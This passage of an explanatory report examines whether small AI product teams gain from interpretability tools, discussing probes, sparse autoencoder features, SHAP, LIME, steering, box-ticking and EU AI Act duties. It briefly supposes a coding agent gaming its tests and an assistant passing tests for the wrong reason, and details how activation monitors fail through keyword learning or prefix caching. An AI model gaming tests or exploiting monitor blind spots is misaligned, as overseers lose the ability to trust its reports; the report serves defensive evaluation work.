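The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, but they were weaker under a strict limit on false alarms. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of the harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%.

Suppose the same rates applied to leaks, and three of the week's 3,000 chats contained one. Either monitor would raise about 30 false alarms a week. On average, the probe would catch 1.3 of the three leaks and the language model 1.65. The five couldn't reasonably let either one block replies by itself. McKenzie and colleagues conclude something similar about their own monitors, and suggest screening everything with a probe and checking the uncertain cases with a language model. With the same amount of computation,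 this combination did better than either method alone.

### When a classifier does as well

The third premise is most convincing when a team can fine-tune an ordinary classifier. At Rakuten, a fine-tuned DeBERTa did at least as well as the SAE probe. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored higher overall than probes on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model.

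*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports the opposite in a preliminary experiment, in which probes beat larger language models at recognising harmful requests. However, the paper acknowledges that the researchers had not fine-tuned those models for the task or put much effort into prompting them. A team that compares a carefully trained probe with a hastily prompted model will tend to overestimate the probe.

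Probes do have one advantage for small companies: they can learn from few real examples. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding only 32 examples from the setting where they would use them, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted model. Half of the 32 were high-stakes conversations, so the furniture company would need about 16 real leaks to do the same. At one leak in 10,000 conversations, it would have to check about 160,000 chats, roughly a year's worth, to find them.

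### The advocates' case

In these comparisons, a probe is a cheap way to classify text, but advocates of interpretability in business promise more. Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, an investor in Goodfire, argue that interpretability could let developers debug, version and patch AI models as they do ordinary software. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* summarises a talk in which Mark Bissell of Goodfire contrasts direct changes to a model with costly LLM judges and fine-tuning.

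Both have a commercial interest in the idea, but it addresses a real problem. A programmer can usually trace a bug in ordinary software to particular lines and change them, but when the furniture assistant fails a test, she adds a sentence to its instructions without knowing whether it will work. Most of the product builders interviewed in 2025 had trouble turning test results into improvements, and a reliable way to find causes inside the model would help with some of those cases.

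Looking inside the model could also reveal that an assistant passes its tests for the wrong reason. Suppose the strangers in the company's 300 conversations are all slightly rude. After preference tuning, the assistant might refuse rude people instead of checking whether the shopper has given the right email. It would pass every test and then give an address to a polite stranger. The team could catch this without looking inside the model by adding polite strangers to the tests, but only if they thought to try it. If they found an SAE feature for rudeness that was active in nearly every refusal, they would have a reason to.

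There is less evidence that interpretability can repair models, and most of it comes from work with people who train them. Ai2 reports that Goodfire tested targeted fixes for Olmo's unwanted behaviour without losing the broader gains from training. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Goodfire says it halved a model's hallucinations, or confident false statements, in one project. That would be impressive, but a small team would need to know what the same money could have achieved through better prompts or document search.

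The furniture company has little reason to look inside its model, because it only writes prompts and anyone who reads a reply can see whether it contains an address. A start-up that fine-tunes its own model has more to gain, since it can act on a fault it finds in the training data. So does a company whose worst failures don't show in the text, such as the seller of a coding agent that might be gaming its tests.

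### Who keeps the libraries working

Even a team with a good reason to look inside a model depends on other people to maintain the tools. Many interpretability libraries come from universities, where researchers can publish a new method but usually can't publish a month's work making an old library support a new model. They can get credit for releasing a library, which may be part of why nnterp, INTERPRETO and MURANO all have papers. But most of that credit comes at release, and a company with a probe in its product needs the library to keep working for years.

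Some maintainers do much better than you would expect from these incentives. For example, SAELens has frequent releases and nnterp has automated tests. But maintainers tend to fix the problems their users report, and most of these users are researchers. A researcher who starts a new experiment every few months may not mind rewriting code for a new version, but this is a nuisance for a small company that wants its monitor to keep running.

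Software that businesses depend on is a safer choice. Many companies run their models on vLLM, so a fault there affects companies that can pay someone to fix it. The five could also freeze the version of every library they use, which would keep their probe working but might prevent them from moving to a newer model. Their test conversations are only text, so they will work with any model.

### Goodfire's larger customers

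A vendor could maintain the tools instead, but vendors have reasons to prefer large customers. Under a November 2026 agreement, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI presents this as independent assessment, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the announcement also names OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire will also publish some of its findings, so outsiders may benefit.

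OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times the $1.25 billion valuation that AI Engineer reports from Goodfire's 2026 funding round. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the talks took place while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, the article reports. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale.

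Small companies can't match that kind of demand. One $1 million engagement brings in as much revenue as about 28 companies that each buy three seats for a year, and it takes one negotiation instead of 28. Goodfire's *our series b* describes working with customers in a shared environment, an arrangement that also suits a few large projects better than hundreds of small ones.

However, a customer's size may matter less than whether it trains its own models. One of Goodfire's first customers was Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up that has developed its own model, according to SiliconANGLE. Unlike the furniture company, small companies like this have the kind of problem Goodfire's tools address.

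Hosting companies may offer small teams a cheaper way to get these tools. According to the job site Simplify, an October 2026 launch by Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, puts Goodfire inside enterprise inference pipelines. A job site's summary is weak evidence, but the idea makes commercial sense because a host already computes the activations and could sell monitoring to many customers at little extra cost. Small customers wouldn't have to maintain a library or hire a specialist.

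### Who might ask for it

Hosts will offer this only if somebody wants it. The furniture company's customers are shops, which mainly need to know how often the assistant leaks addresses and what the company does about it. Test results and a log of blocked replies would show both.

Customers in regulated industries may ask for more. Deng and colleagues cite a study of German practitioners whose requirements for explanation came partly from clients and partly from regulation and company policy. They also report that leading firms have begun to include responsible AI criteria in procurement, requiring tools to meet certain risk thresholds before deployment. A five-person supplier might have to meet those thresholds to win a contract. But if the threshold is a maximum rate of harmful outputs, the supplier can show compliance by testing the model from the outside. It would need interpretability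 only if the buyer asked for the reasons behind an output or for a monitor on the model's internals.

An insurer could judge better what works, because it sees claims from many companies while the five see only their own leaks. If companies that monitor activations made fewer claims, the insurer could charge them lower premiums. This would give a small company a reason to prevent even losses larger than its bank balance. But the insurer would first need years of claims from companies with and without such monitors, and probably very few small companies have one.

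Investors could ask start-ups about rare failures before investing, as they already ask about accuracy. They would need to word the question carefully, because teams tend to work on whatever their investors measure. If an investor asked only whether a company used interpretability tools, the easiest way to say yes would be to install SHAP.

A tool may not help customers even if they ask for it. One consultancy in the study by Hopkins and Booth gave its clients Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, to increase their trust in its models. It had to design a new interface for each type of data, but the clients didn't know how to interpret the scores.

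## Misapplication: when a tool is used but misread

The consultancy's clients knew that they didn't understand their Shapley scores. Someone who confidently misreads a score can do more damage, for example by trying to fix a part of the product that was working.

Misapplication means using a method where its assumptions fail, or drawing a conclusion that its output doesn't support. Changing a method isn't necessarily misapplication, because adaptation does that too. Goodfire and Rakuten trained their probes on artificial messages, then tested them on real ones to find out whether the difference mattered. If they had skipped that test and relied on the probes' accuracy on artificial messages, they would have misapplied the method, even if the probes happened to work on real ones.

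### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use standard explanation tools to find faults in a model. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted such problems in 1994 US census data and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000.

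Eleven people at a large technology company explored a dataset and a model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a transparent model type that includes explainable boosting machines. In one planted fault, 10% of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the eleven noticed anything odd. One person who saw the jump commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

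On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, recruited through company mailing lists and social media. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the labels on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Compared with those who saw the correct charts, these people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model. Two thirds of all respondents gave the model a high rating for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on the chart for a single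 prediction meant, and more than half didn't understand them at all.

People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People also read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, so a small team with tabular data has a reason to choose a transparent model.

The study is weaker evidence about small teams that build chatbots, because it used tabular data, nobody's own product was at stake, and the 197 participants could not explore the data themselves. An engineer at a five-person company probably knows her data better than the participants knew a 1994 census, though she has fewer colleagues to catch her mistakes. But the general finding doesn't rest on this study alone, since Kaur (2024) cites several in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

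### When SHAP splits the credit

Only three of the eleven noticed that the census data contained education twice, once as a category and once as a number. When inputs carry the same information, the credit for a prediction can be split between them, so each looks less important than it is. Such inputs can also mislead someone looking for a cause.

SHAP's calculation starts from *v*(*S*), the model's average prediction when the inputs in a set *S* keep their actual values and the others vary. With two inputs, *L* and *C*, the score for *L* is:

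φ(*L*) = ½[*v*(*L*) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(*L*, *C*) − *v*(*C*)]

This is the average of *L*'s effect when added first and its effect when added second. With more inputs, SHAP averages the effect over every possible order of adding them, or estimates that average.

Suppose half of the furniture company's shops use a particular courier. Those shops all added the line "confirm delivery details" to the assistant's instructions because the courier's set-up guide told them to, and no other shop has the line. The assistant leaks an address in 4% of test conversations for the shops that use the courier and in none for the rest, and the cause is the line rather than the courier.

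The programmer fits a small model that predicts the leak rate from *L* (the line) and *C* (the courier), each of which is 1 if present and 0 if not. At least three formulas fit her data perfectly. For a shop with both, they give these SHAP scores, in percentage points above the average leak rate of 2%:

| Formula | Score for the line | Score for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| 4*L* | 2 | 0 |
| 4*C* | 0 | 2 |
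| 2*L* + 2*C* | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, *v*(∅) is 2, *v*(*L*) and *v*(*C*) are both 3, and *v*(*L*, *C*) is 4, so each input gets ½(3 − 2) + ½(4 − 3) = 1. Many training methods would produce this formula because they favour small coefficients. The programmer might conclude that the courier causes half of the leaks and persuade the shops to drop it, which would not reduce leaks as long as the line stayed.

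The scores describe her model correctly, but they don't show what causes leaks. To get *v*(*L*) = 3, SHAP also has to use the model's prediction for shops that have the line but not the courier. No such shops exist, so she can't tell from her data whether that prediction is right.

Some versions of SHAP avoid impossible combinations by varying the courier only as it varies among shops that have the line. Then *v*(*L*) and *v*(*C*) are both 4, and all three formulas produce a score of 1 for the line and 1 for the courier. SHAP therefore gives the courier half the credit even for 4*L*, which doesn't use the courier.

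When two things always occur together, no method of dividing credit between them can separate their effects. The programmer can test each one separately by creating one test shop with only the line and another with only the courier, then running 300 conversations on each. If the line is the cause, she should see about 12 leaks in the first shop and none in the second.

### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

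LIME fits its linear formula to altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance, and most users probably accept the default. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that it isn't clear what aspect of an explanation this choice is meant to control.

LIME's scores can change a lot depending on how it weights the altered prompts. Suppose a prompt contains the same address in an order record and an old email, and the assistant leaks it whenever at least one copy is present. LIME tries all four combinations of keeping and deleting the two copies. If it weights them equally, each copy gets a score of 0.50. If each deletion cuts the weight to a tenth, the scores depend mostly on cases where the other copy is still there, and each falls to 0.09. Two users who chose these different weightings would disagree about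 whether the order record was an important cause, even with the same model and prompt.

Running LIME with two or three settings would reveal the problem. Deleting both copies together and counting the leaks would settle it.

### Why word scores say little about a long reply

Each token of a reply needs its own set of scores, so a 200-token reply to a 2,000-token prompt has 400,000 scores for the prompt alone. The model also reads the part of the reply it has already written. After "Your order is going to", an address is a natural continuation, so the scores for the street name may point to those words and to the order record. But the assistant made the choice that mattered earlier, when it began to answer instead of asking for the shopper's email.

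The programmer could instead score each part of the prompt by its effect on the probability of the whole reply, but that explains only one exact wording. Suppose that with the line about delivery details, the assistant writes "It's going to 14 Rose Lane" in 3% of conversations and "Delivery address: 14 Rose Lane" in 1%. Without the line, it writes the first in 1% and the second in 3%. Deleting the line cuts the probability of the first reply to a third, so the line gets a high score for that reply, even though the assistant leaks the address in 4% of conversations either way.

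The useful question for a product team is usually whether a reply has some property, such as containing an address. The team can answer it by counting the replies that do, without attribution software.

### Watching people use fairness toolkits

The closest parallel to a small team trying a free tool comes from fairness research. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed 11 people in industry, all of whom had encountered fairness problems at work, as they tried Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 for the first time. Two worked at companies with 50 to 249 staff and eight at organisations with at least 5,000, so even the smallest companies were at or above the upper size limit for a small applied team.

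The participants had to build a model to predict which Portuguese secondary school students needed tutoring. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive input. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair just by removing or ignoring sensitive inputs. This works only if nothing else in the data stands in for those inputs, but none of the seven considered whether anything did.

Seven of the 11 participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. The switch could be sensible if the school only needed a yes or no. But if 30 students fall below the cutoff and the school has ten tutoring places, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show who needs help most. Only two of the 11 objected to choosing the form of the problem to suit the toolkit.

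Most participants copied example code from the documentation. Only one tried to think through what a particular fairness measure would imply. The interviews lasted an hour, which may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work because they were always short of time. In a separate survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

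Deng and colleagues watched people change their question to suit the software, which an interview might have missed because few people would volunteer it. A small team is likely to face similar time pressure and could easily copy an example guardrail whose default categories don't cover the harm it is worried about.

### A probe that counts words

Newer methods can fail in similar ways. Suppose a language model writes the furniture company's training examples and begins most of the leaking replies with "Sure, your order is going to". A probe could score nearly 100% by recognising that phrase. It might then flag "your refund is going to your card" and miss a leak that begins differently.

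*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure in probes for harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply on other datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in one collection and 42% in another. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, mostly scoring above 95%.

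The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for the same Llama model recognised only 21% of the altered requests from one collection as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, this rose to 96%. The probe had evidently learned much more about how people phrase harmful requests than about harm itself.

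More recent results are better. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on prompts in which harmful and harmless requests share alarming words. A harmless prompt might ask how to "kill" a Python process, for example. He measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best word-based classifier. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

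*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text. So a probe can detect more than vocabulary, but a team can't assume its own probe does.

The five could train a word-counting classifier on the same examples, which takes minutes and needs no GPU. If it does as well as the probe, they have no evidence that the probe is more than a keyword detector. They should also write perhaps 50 pairs of similarly worded replies in which only one leaks, and check whether the probe can tell which.

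A team may also want to keep its probe when it changes models. Tsatsos moved his probes, unchanged, from four base models to two later versions of each, and the AUC on the original prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Compressing a model to fit on a cheaper GPU is usually safe too. *ProbeX*, an open-source project for monitoring live models, found that several standard compression methods left its probes intact, but crude rounding to four bits cut the AUC of its privacy probe by 0.23. A team can therefore reasonably reuse a probe if it reruns its labelled examples on the new or compressed model.

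### A feature that doesn't match its label

An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on how automatic labelling goes wrong. Inspecting 32,768 features at a minute each would take a person 546 hours, so language models write most of the labels.

Even when a feature's label looks right, the feature may miss some examples because of feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive on some arbitrary examples where another feature is active instead. A feature labelled "street addresses" might respond to "22 Mill Road" but miss "14 Rose Lane" because a feature for flowers is active instead. If the five blocked replies whenever the address feature was active, a reply containing the Rose Lane customer's address would not be blocked.

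A feature's label may also hold only for the kind of text people used to find it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE trained on text in which gender and profession are strongly correlated. Researchers find a feature that links the two and change it to reduce bias. The change might fail on text without that correlation, because the feature could do something else there.

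Even an accurate description of when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. Few features had a consistent effect across contexts.

The five only need to check the labels they plan to use, not all 32,768. For the address feature, they could read 100 passages where it is active and 100 that contain addresses, and count the mistakes in each group. To find out whether the feature affects leaks, they would also have to switch it off and rerun their test conversations.

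### Steering that breaks something else

People are tempted to stop testing steering too early because its effect is so visible. The five raise the strength of their privacy vector until leaks fall from six in 300 conversations to zero. But all 300 conversations involve a stranger who wants an address, so an assistant that refused every request would also have zero leaks.

Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that changes based on explanations can break a model's behaviour elsewhere, and they cite work in which steering with SAE features did worse than simpler methods. The effect can also differ between prompts. Hoang notes that steering sometimes pushes a model in the opposite direction from the one intended. If steering stopped six leaks to rude strangers but caused two to polite ones, for example, the average would show only an improvement.

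The team therefore needs a second set of 300 conversations, in which genuine customers ask ordinary questions, and should run both sets with and without steering. If correct answers to the genuine customers fall from 285 to 240, the vector is doing too much damage. A fall from 285 to 279 could be chance, so a test of this size can't rule out small losses. Comparing each conversation with and without steering would also show which answers got worse.

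### A monitor that never receives the text

An accurate probe can still miss text because of the software around it. Many prompts share an opening, such as a shop's instructions. With prefix caching, an inference engine reuses its earlier computation for that opening, so a monitor has no new activations to read there.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* gives a small example. After the engine has processed a sentence that starts "The quick brown fox", it receives "The quick brown fox jumped over the dog". It takes the first four words from its cache and processes only the last four. Anyone who needs activations for the whole sentence must have stored those for the first half and join the two parts.

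*ProbeX* found that monitors reading tokens inside the prompt were "94.4% blind" on one workload where prompts shared their openings. A probe that read only the last token was unaffected because the engine always recomputes that token. Forcing the engine to recompute every token fixed the problem but cut the number of requests it could handle by more than half.

That percentage comes from one project's test of its own software, and a different workload would change it. Other sources support the mechanism. LMCache's *Hidden states*, a manual page for caching software, warns that restoring the usual cache alone leaves later stages with "truncated or wrong activations". The fix it describes is off by default. Caches can also cover most of a prompt. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that about 96% of prompt tokens for Claude and Codex came from the cache.

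The probe may have already scored a cached token when the model first processed it. Schmitt-Ulms explains that a token's hidden state depends on the text before it, so if the opening is identical, the old score is still valid. A team could save the probe's scores and reuse them. Monitoring is at risk if the software discards those scores, or if it is meant to average over the whole conversation but, without the team knowing, averages over only the last few words.

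The five could run into this problem. To cover replies as well as prompts, they planned to send each finished conversation back to the model. The engine would have just processed and cached nearly all of that text, so a home-made monitor might read very little of it. vLLM's built-in feature avoids the problem because it stores hidden states in the same memory system as the cache.

Teams can easily test for this by sending the same conversation twice and comparing the probe's scores, and by checking that the monitor received one activation vector per token. If the second run differs, the cache is probably responsible.

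### What the checks cost

The table assumes that the five already have their test conversations and labelled replies, and uses the earlier prices of $1 per million tokens and $3 per GPU-hour. The working times are rough estimates.

| Possible mistake | Check | Computing | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a SHAP or LIME score as a cause | Change one input at a time and count the leaks in 300 conversations per version | about $1 | 2 hours |
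| Explaining only one wording of a reply | Count all replies with the fault, however the model words them | included above | none extra |
| Trusting a probe that counts words | Compare it with a word-counting classifier and test it on 50 matched pairs | under $1 | half a day |
| Using an old probe on a changed model | Rerun the labelled examples | under $1 | half an hour |
| Trusting an SAE label | Read 200 passages, then switch the feature off and count leaks | about $1 | half a day |
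| Steering that harms other abilities | Run 300 ordinary requests with and without it | about $1 | 1 day |
| Missing cached text | Send one conversation twice and compare | a few cents | half an hour |

Checking a probe costs very little money, but it could take longer than the original experiment. A programmer who has spent an afternoon on a probe may not want to spend another half day finding out that it only measures word count. Even so, spending that half day is much better than relying on a faulty probe for a year.

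### When a rough explanation still helps

An explanation can be useful for debugging even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the assistant's prompt has 20 lines, one of which causes the leaks. If the programmer deletes lines one at a time in random order and reruns the tests, she needs 10.5 tries on average to find it. An attribution tool picks out three lines, which include the one causing the leaks 60% of the time. If she tries those three first and then the rest, the average falls to six. The tool saves her tries as long as its three lines include the cause more than 15% of the time, which is the rate for three lines picked at random.

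Using a chart to find possible problems only works if the user tests them. In the census study, some people used the charts this way. One survey participant saw the jump in the chart and asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Others invented a reason for what they saw and moved on. The study had no group that worked without a tool, so it can't show whether the charts helped or hurt overall.

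A later experiment offers some support for using rough explanations. Kantamneni and colleagues improved their "living room" probe with the help of machine-written labels. They didn't have to rely on the labels being correct because they could measure the result.

Practitioners often lack such a measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, most of whom had found explanations helpful, but 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The most common check, also used by 44%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This would catch an absurd explanation but not a wrong one that the expert already believed. If the programmer had always distrusted the courier, SHAP's score would have seemed to confirm that distrust.

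The five could find out whether explanations help them by recording their next ten bugs. For each bug, they would write down the tool's three suspected causes before testing, then note whether the tests confirmed one of them. If each bug has about 20 possible causes, three random guesses per bug would include the right cause for one or two of the ten bugs, and would do so for six or more only about once in 700 sets of ten.

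## Box-ticking: tools used to show compliance

Box-ticking means using a tool to show that you used it, when no result would change a decision. For example, a team might run a tool every month because a customer's contract requires it, and file the charts unread. A team that checks the same tool's guesses against ten real bugs, by contrast, is trying to find out whether the tool works.

### A test for box-ticking

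A team is box-ticking if no result from the tool could change what the team does. If a furniture company tests its assistant before each release and would delay a release that leaked addresses, it isn't box-ticking, even if the assistant passes every time. A team that installs a tool only to please an investor isn't box-ticking either, if it acts on what the tool finds.

Forms that a team fills in late are a harder case. Suppose the five launch the assistant in March, and in May a shop asks for a completed risk assessment. If they have already decided to write "low" in every row, they are box-ticking. But the assistant is still running, so the form could still lead them to change it. Filling in the privacy row might remind them that they have never tested the assistant with polite strangers, and prompt them to do so. Once a project has ended and nobody can change or withdraw the product,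 a form can affect only the next project, and only if somebody reads it.

Box-ticking is a matter of degree, because a required report can also reveal a bug by accident. Suppose a contract requires a monthly count of blocked replies, which the programmer pastes into an email without much thought. In June she notices that the count has tripled, and she finds a bug. The June report changed what the team did, so it wasn't pure box-ticking, but it was a poor way to find bugs. If three reports a year contain a sign of trouble and she has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each, she will miss all three about 73% of the time. If a script sends the reports and nobody at the company looks at them, she will always miss all three.

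Finally, suppose the assistant adds an explanation to each reply, such as "Your parcel is late because of bad weather", and nobody at the company checks whether these explanations are true. This is box-ticking, because a false explanation wouldn't lead the company to change anything. It can also harm the shopper, who may wait for a parcel that is actually lost. The company would pass the test if it read 50 explanations a week and had agreed to remove the feature if more than two were false.

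Outsiders can rarely apply the test directly, because it concerns what a team would have done. They can instead look for signs of box-ticking, such as a form dated after the launch or identical answers for very different projects.

### Fairness toolkits in 2022

Concern about box-ticking predates today's chatbots. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 machine learning practitioners recruited between April and June 2022. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. They came from research and industry, in fields such as healthcare and finance. The paper's description of the participants doesn't give their employers' size, so it can't show whether small teams behave differently.

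Everyone planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task. Before the tutorial they seldom thought about fairness. Afterwards they discussed which outputs might be unfair and how fairness might trade off against accuracy, so the toolkits did some good.

However, 12 of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value: six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. They applied every available fairness measure without considering what it meant, and accepted a model once some measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. One experienced participant complained that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox".

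Much of what the 12 did was misapplication rather than box-ticking. Anyone who would have rejected the model because of a bad score was using the result, even if it was the wrong score. The study also can't show what these people would do at work, since no hospital was waiting to use their model.

But participants described working conditions that lead to box-ticking. Their organisations often set no requirements about harm, and the people who had ordered a model usually decided whether to deploy it. A data scientist who has no influence over a release can't change it by reporting a fairness score. A company of five has an advantage here, because the person who runs the test can probably tell the founder about it directly.

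Small teams also have a disadvantage, because someone like the furniture company's programmer would mostly learn about fairness from code. Half of the participants who had learned mainly that way looked at every measure without thinking about what each one meant, while all ten who had learned by working with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose their measures to suit the case.

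### Templates completed for clients

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe box-ticking they saw in real projects. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation and interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. They don't give the organisation's headcount, but since it had a governance team as well as several project teams, it had specialists that a small applied team lacks.

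The governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching, but the data scientists still did the minimum. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Another, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. One team filled in its templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied.

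That last team is a very clear case of box-ticking. The data scientist who skipped sections is harder to judge. She used the part of the template that could affect her work, and the rest may have been irrelevant, but she couldn't know that without thinking about it.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led people to associate responsible AI with race and gender. When a project involved neither, these people didn't consider other risks, such as privacy. A team that sells a furniture assistant could easily make the same mistake.

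To get people's attention, the researchers then built a system that uses a language model to write short, alarming stories about harm that a participant's own product might cause. In the paper's opening example, a maintenance model learns that few people use the accessible lift in an office building and keeps delaying its repairs, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Those who saw the alarming stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm.

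A small team could do the same in an afternoon by asking a language model for ten such stories about its product. Listing more harms is only a start, though. One participant said he would be motivated to filter his training data, but the study measured only early signs of reflection, not whether anyone later changed a product. The observations also come from a single organisation, which didn't allow the researchers to record meetings.

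### A start-up with about ten developers

The best evidence about a small team comes from *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study of a start-up that makes training and support software for industry and employs about ten people in development and related roles. Its products don't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders decided to prepare for the stricter rules anyway.

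In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements drawn from the Act. For each one, they wrote down what they already did and what they could add. Then they plotted the resulting plans on a chart of effort against impact. The company's management considered 90 minutes the most time it could spare.

Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events, and the team had been planning to install Langfuse, a free tool that records each step an AI system takes, because customers' error reports were often incomplete. Other requirements needed almost no work. For example, the company checked its product and found that it already told users they were dealing with an AI.

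The developers were much less interested in technical documentation and formal risk management. They judged the benefit of documentation beyond compliance to be "negligible", and both requirements fell in the high-effort, low-impact corner of the chart. According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, this was because the team took requirements seriously if they helped users or the developers themselves, but saw them as box-ticking if they seemed to help only auditors.

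This explanation is plausible, but it describes the developers' opinions of the requirements, which could be wrong. A written list of risks might have helped them too. Developers also have an obvious reason to rate a debugging tool above a form. A requirement that helps only auditors can still be worthwhile, since an auditor may stop a dangerous product that its makers would have shipped.

By the test above, the check on user notices wasn't box-ticking, even though it changed nothing. If a screen had lacked a notice, the team would presumably have added one. The logs are more clearly not box-ticking, because developers use them to find faults.

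The start-up was also an unusually favourable case. It already held certificates for information security and AI management, and it had an AI governance officer, which few companies of its size have. The officer, Jarvers, helped run the workshop and had a professional stake in its success. An outside researcher co-led it, but the participants knew that a colleague would read their answers. The study followed the resulting work for only eight weeks.

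### What EU law requires of a small company

The AI Act is the most detailed law that a small applied team is likely to face, and it applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU. Its duties depend on the company's role and how risky the use is. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses one in its work. If the furniture company sells to European shops, it is probably a provider and the shops are deployers, even though somebody else trained the model. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for small German companies, warns that putting your own logo on another company's API can be enough to make you a provider.

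The guide classes chatbots for standard enquiries as low-risk. Their providers don't have to register them or write technical documentation. The strictest duties fall on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

| Duty | Who it applies to | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff | All providers and deployers | February 2025, in a stricter form until the 2026 amendment |
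| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content so that software can recognise it, with some exceptions | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight, and let deployers interpret the output | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery |

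The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act*. The National Law Review cautions companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, and the rules in the first three rows of the table already apply.

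Small companies can document a high-risk system in a simplified form, although Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos complain that the official template was still missing eighteen months after the Act became law. Small companies also face lower maximum fines. For most violations, their limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower, while large companies face the higher of the two. A company with a turnover of €1 million could therefore have to pay at most €30,000. The 2026 amendment extended much of this relief to somewhat larger companies.

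In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, a small recruitment start-up has gained 16 months but will eventually have to do much the same work.

### Whether the law requires a look inside the model

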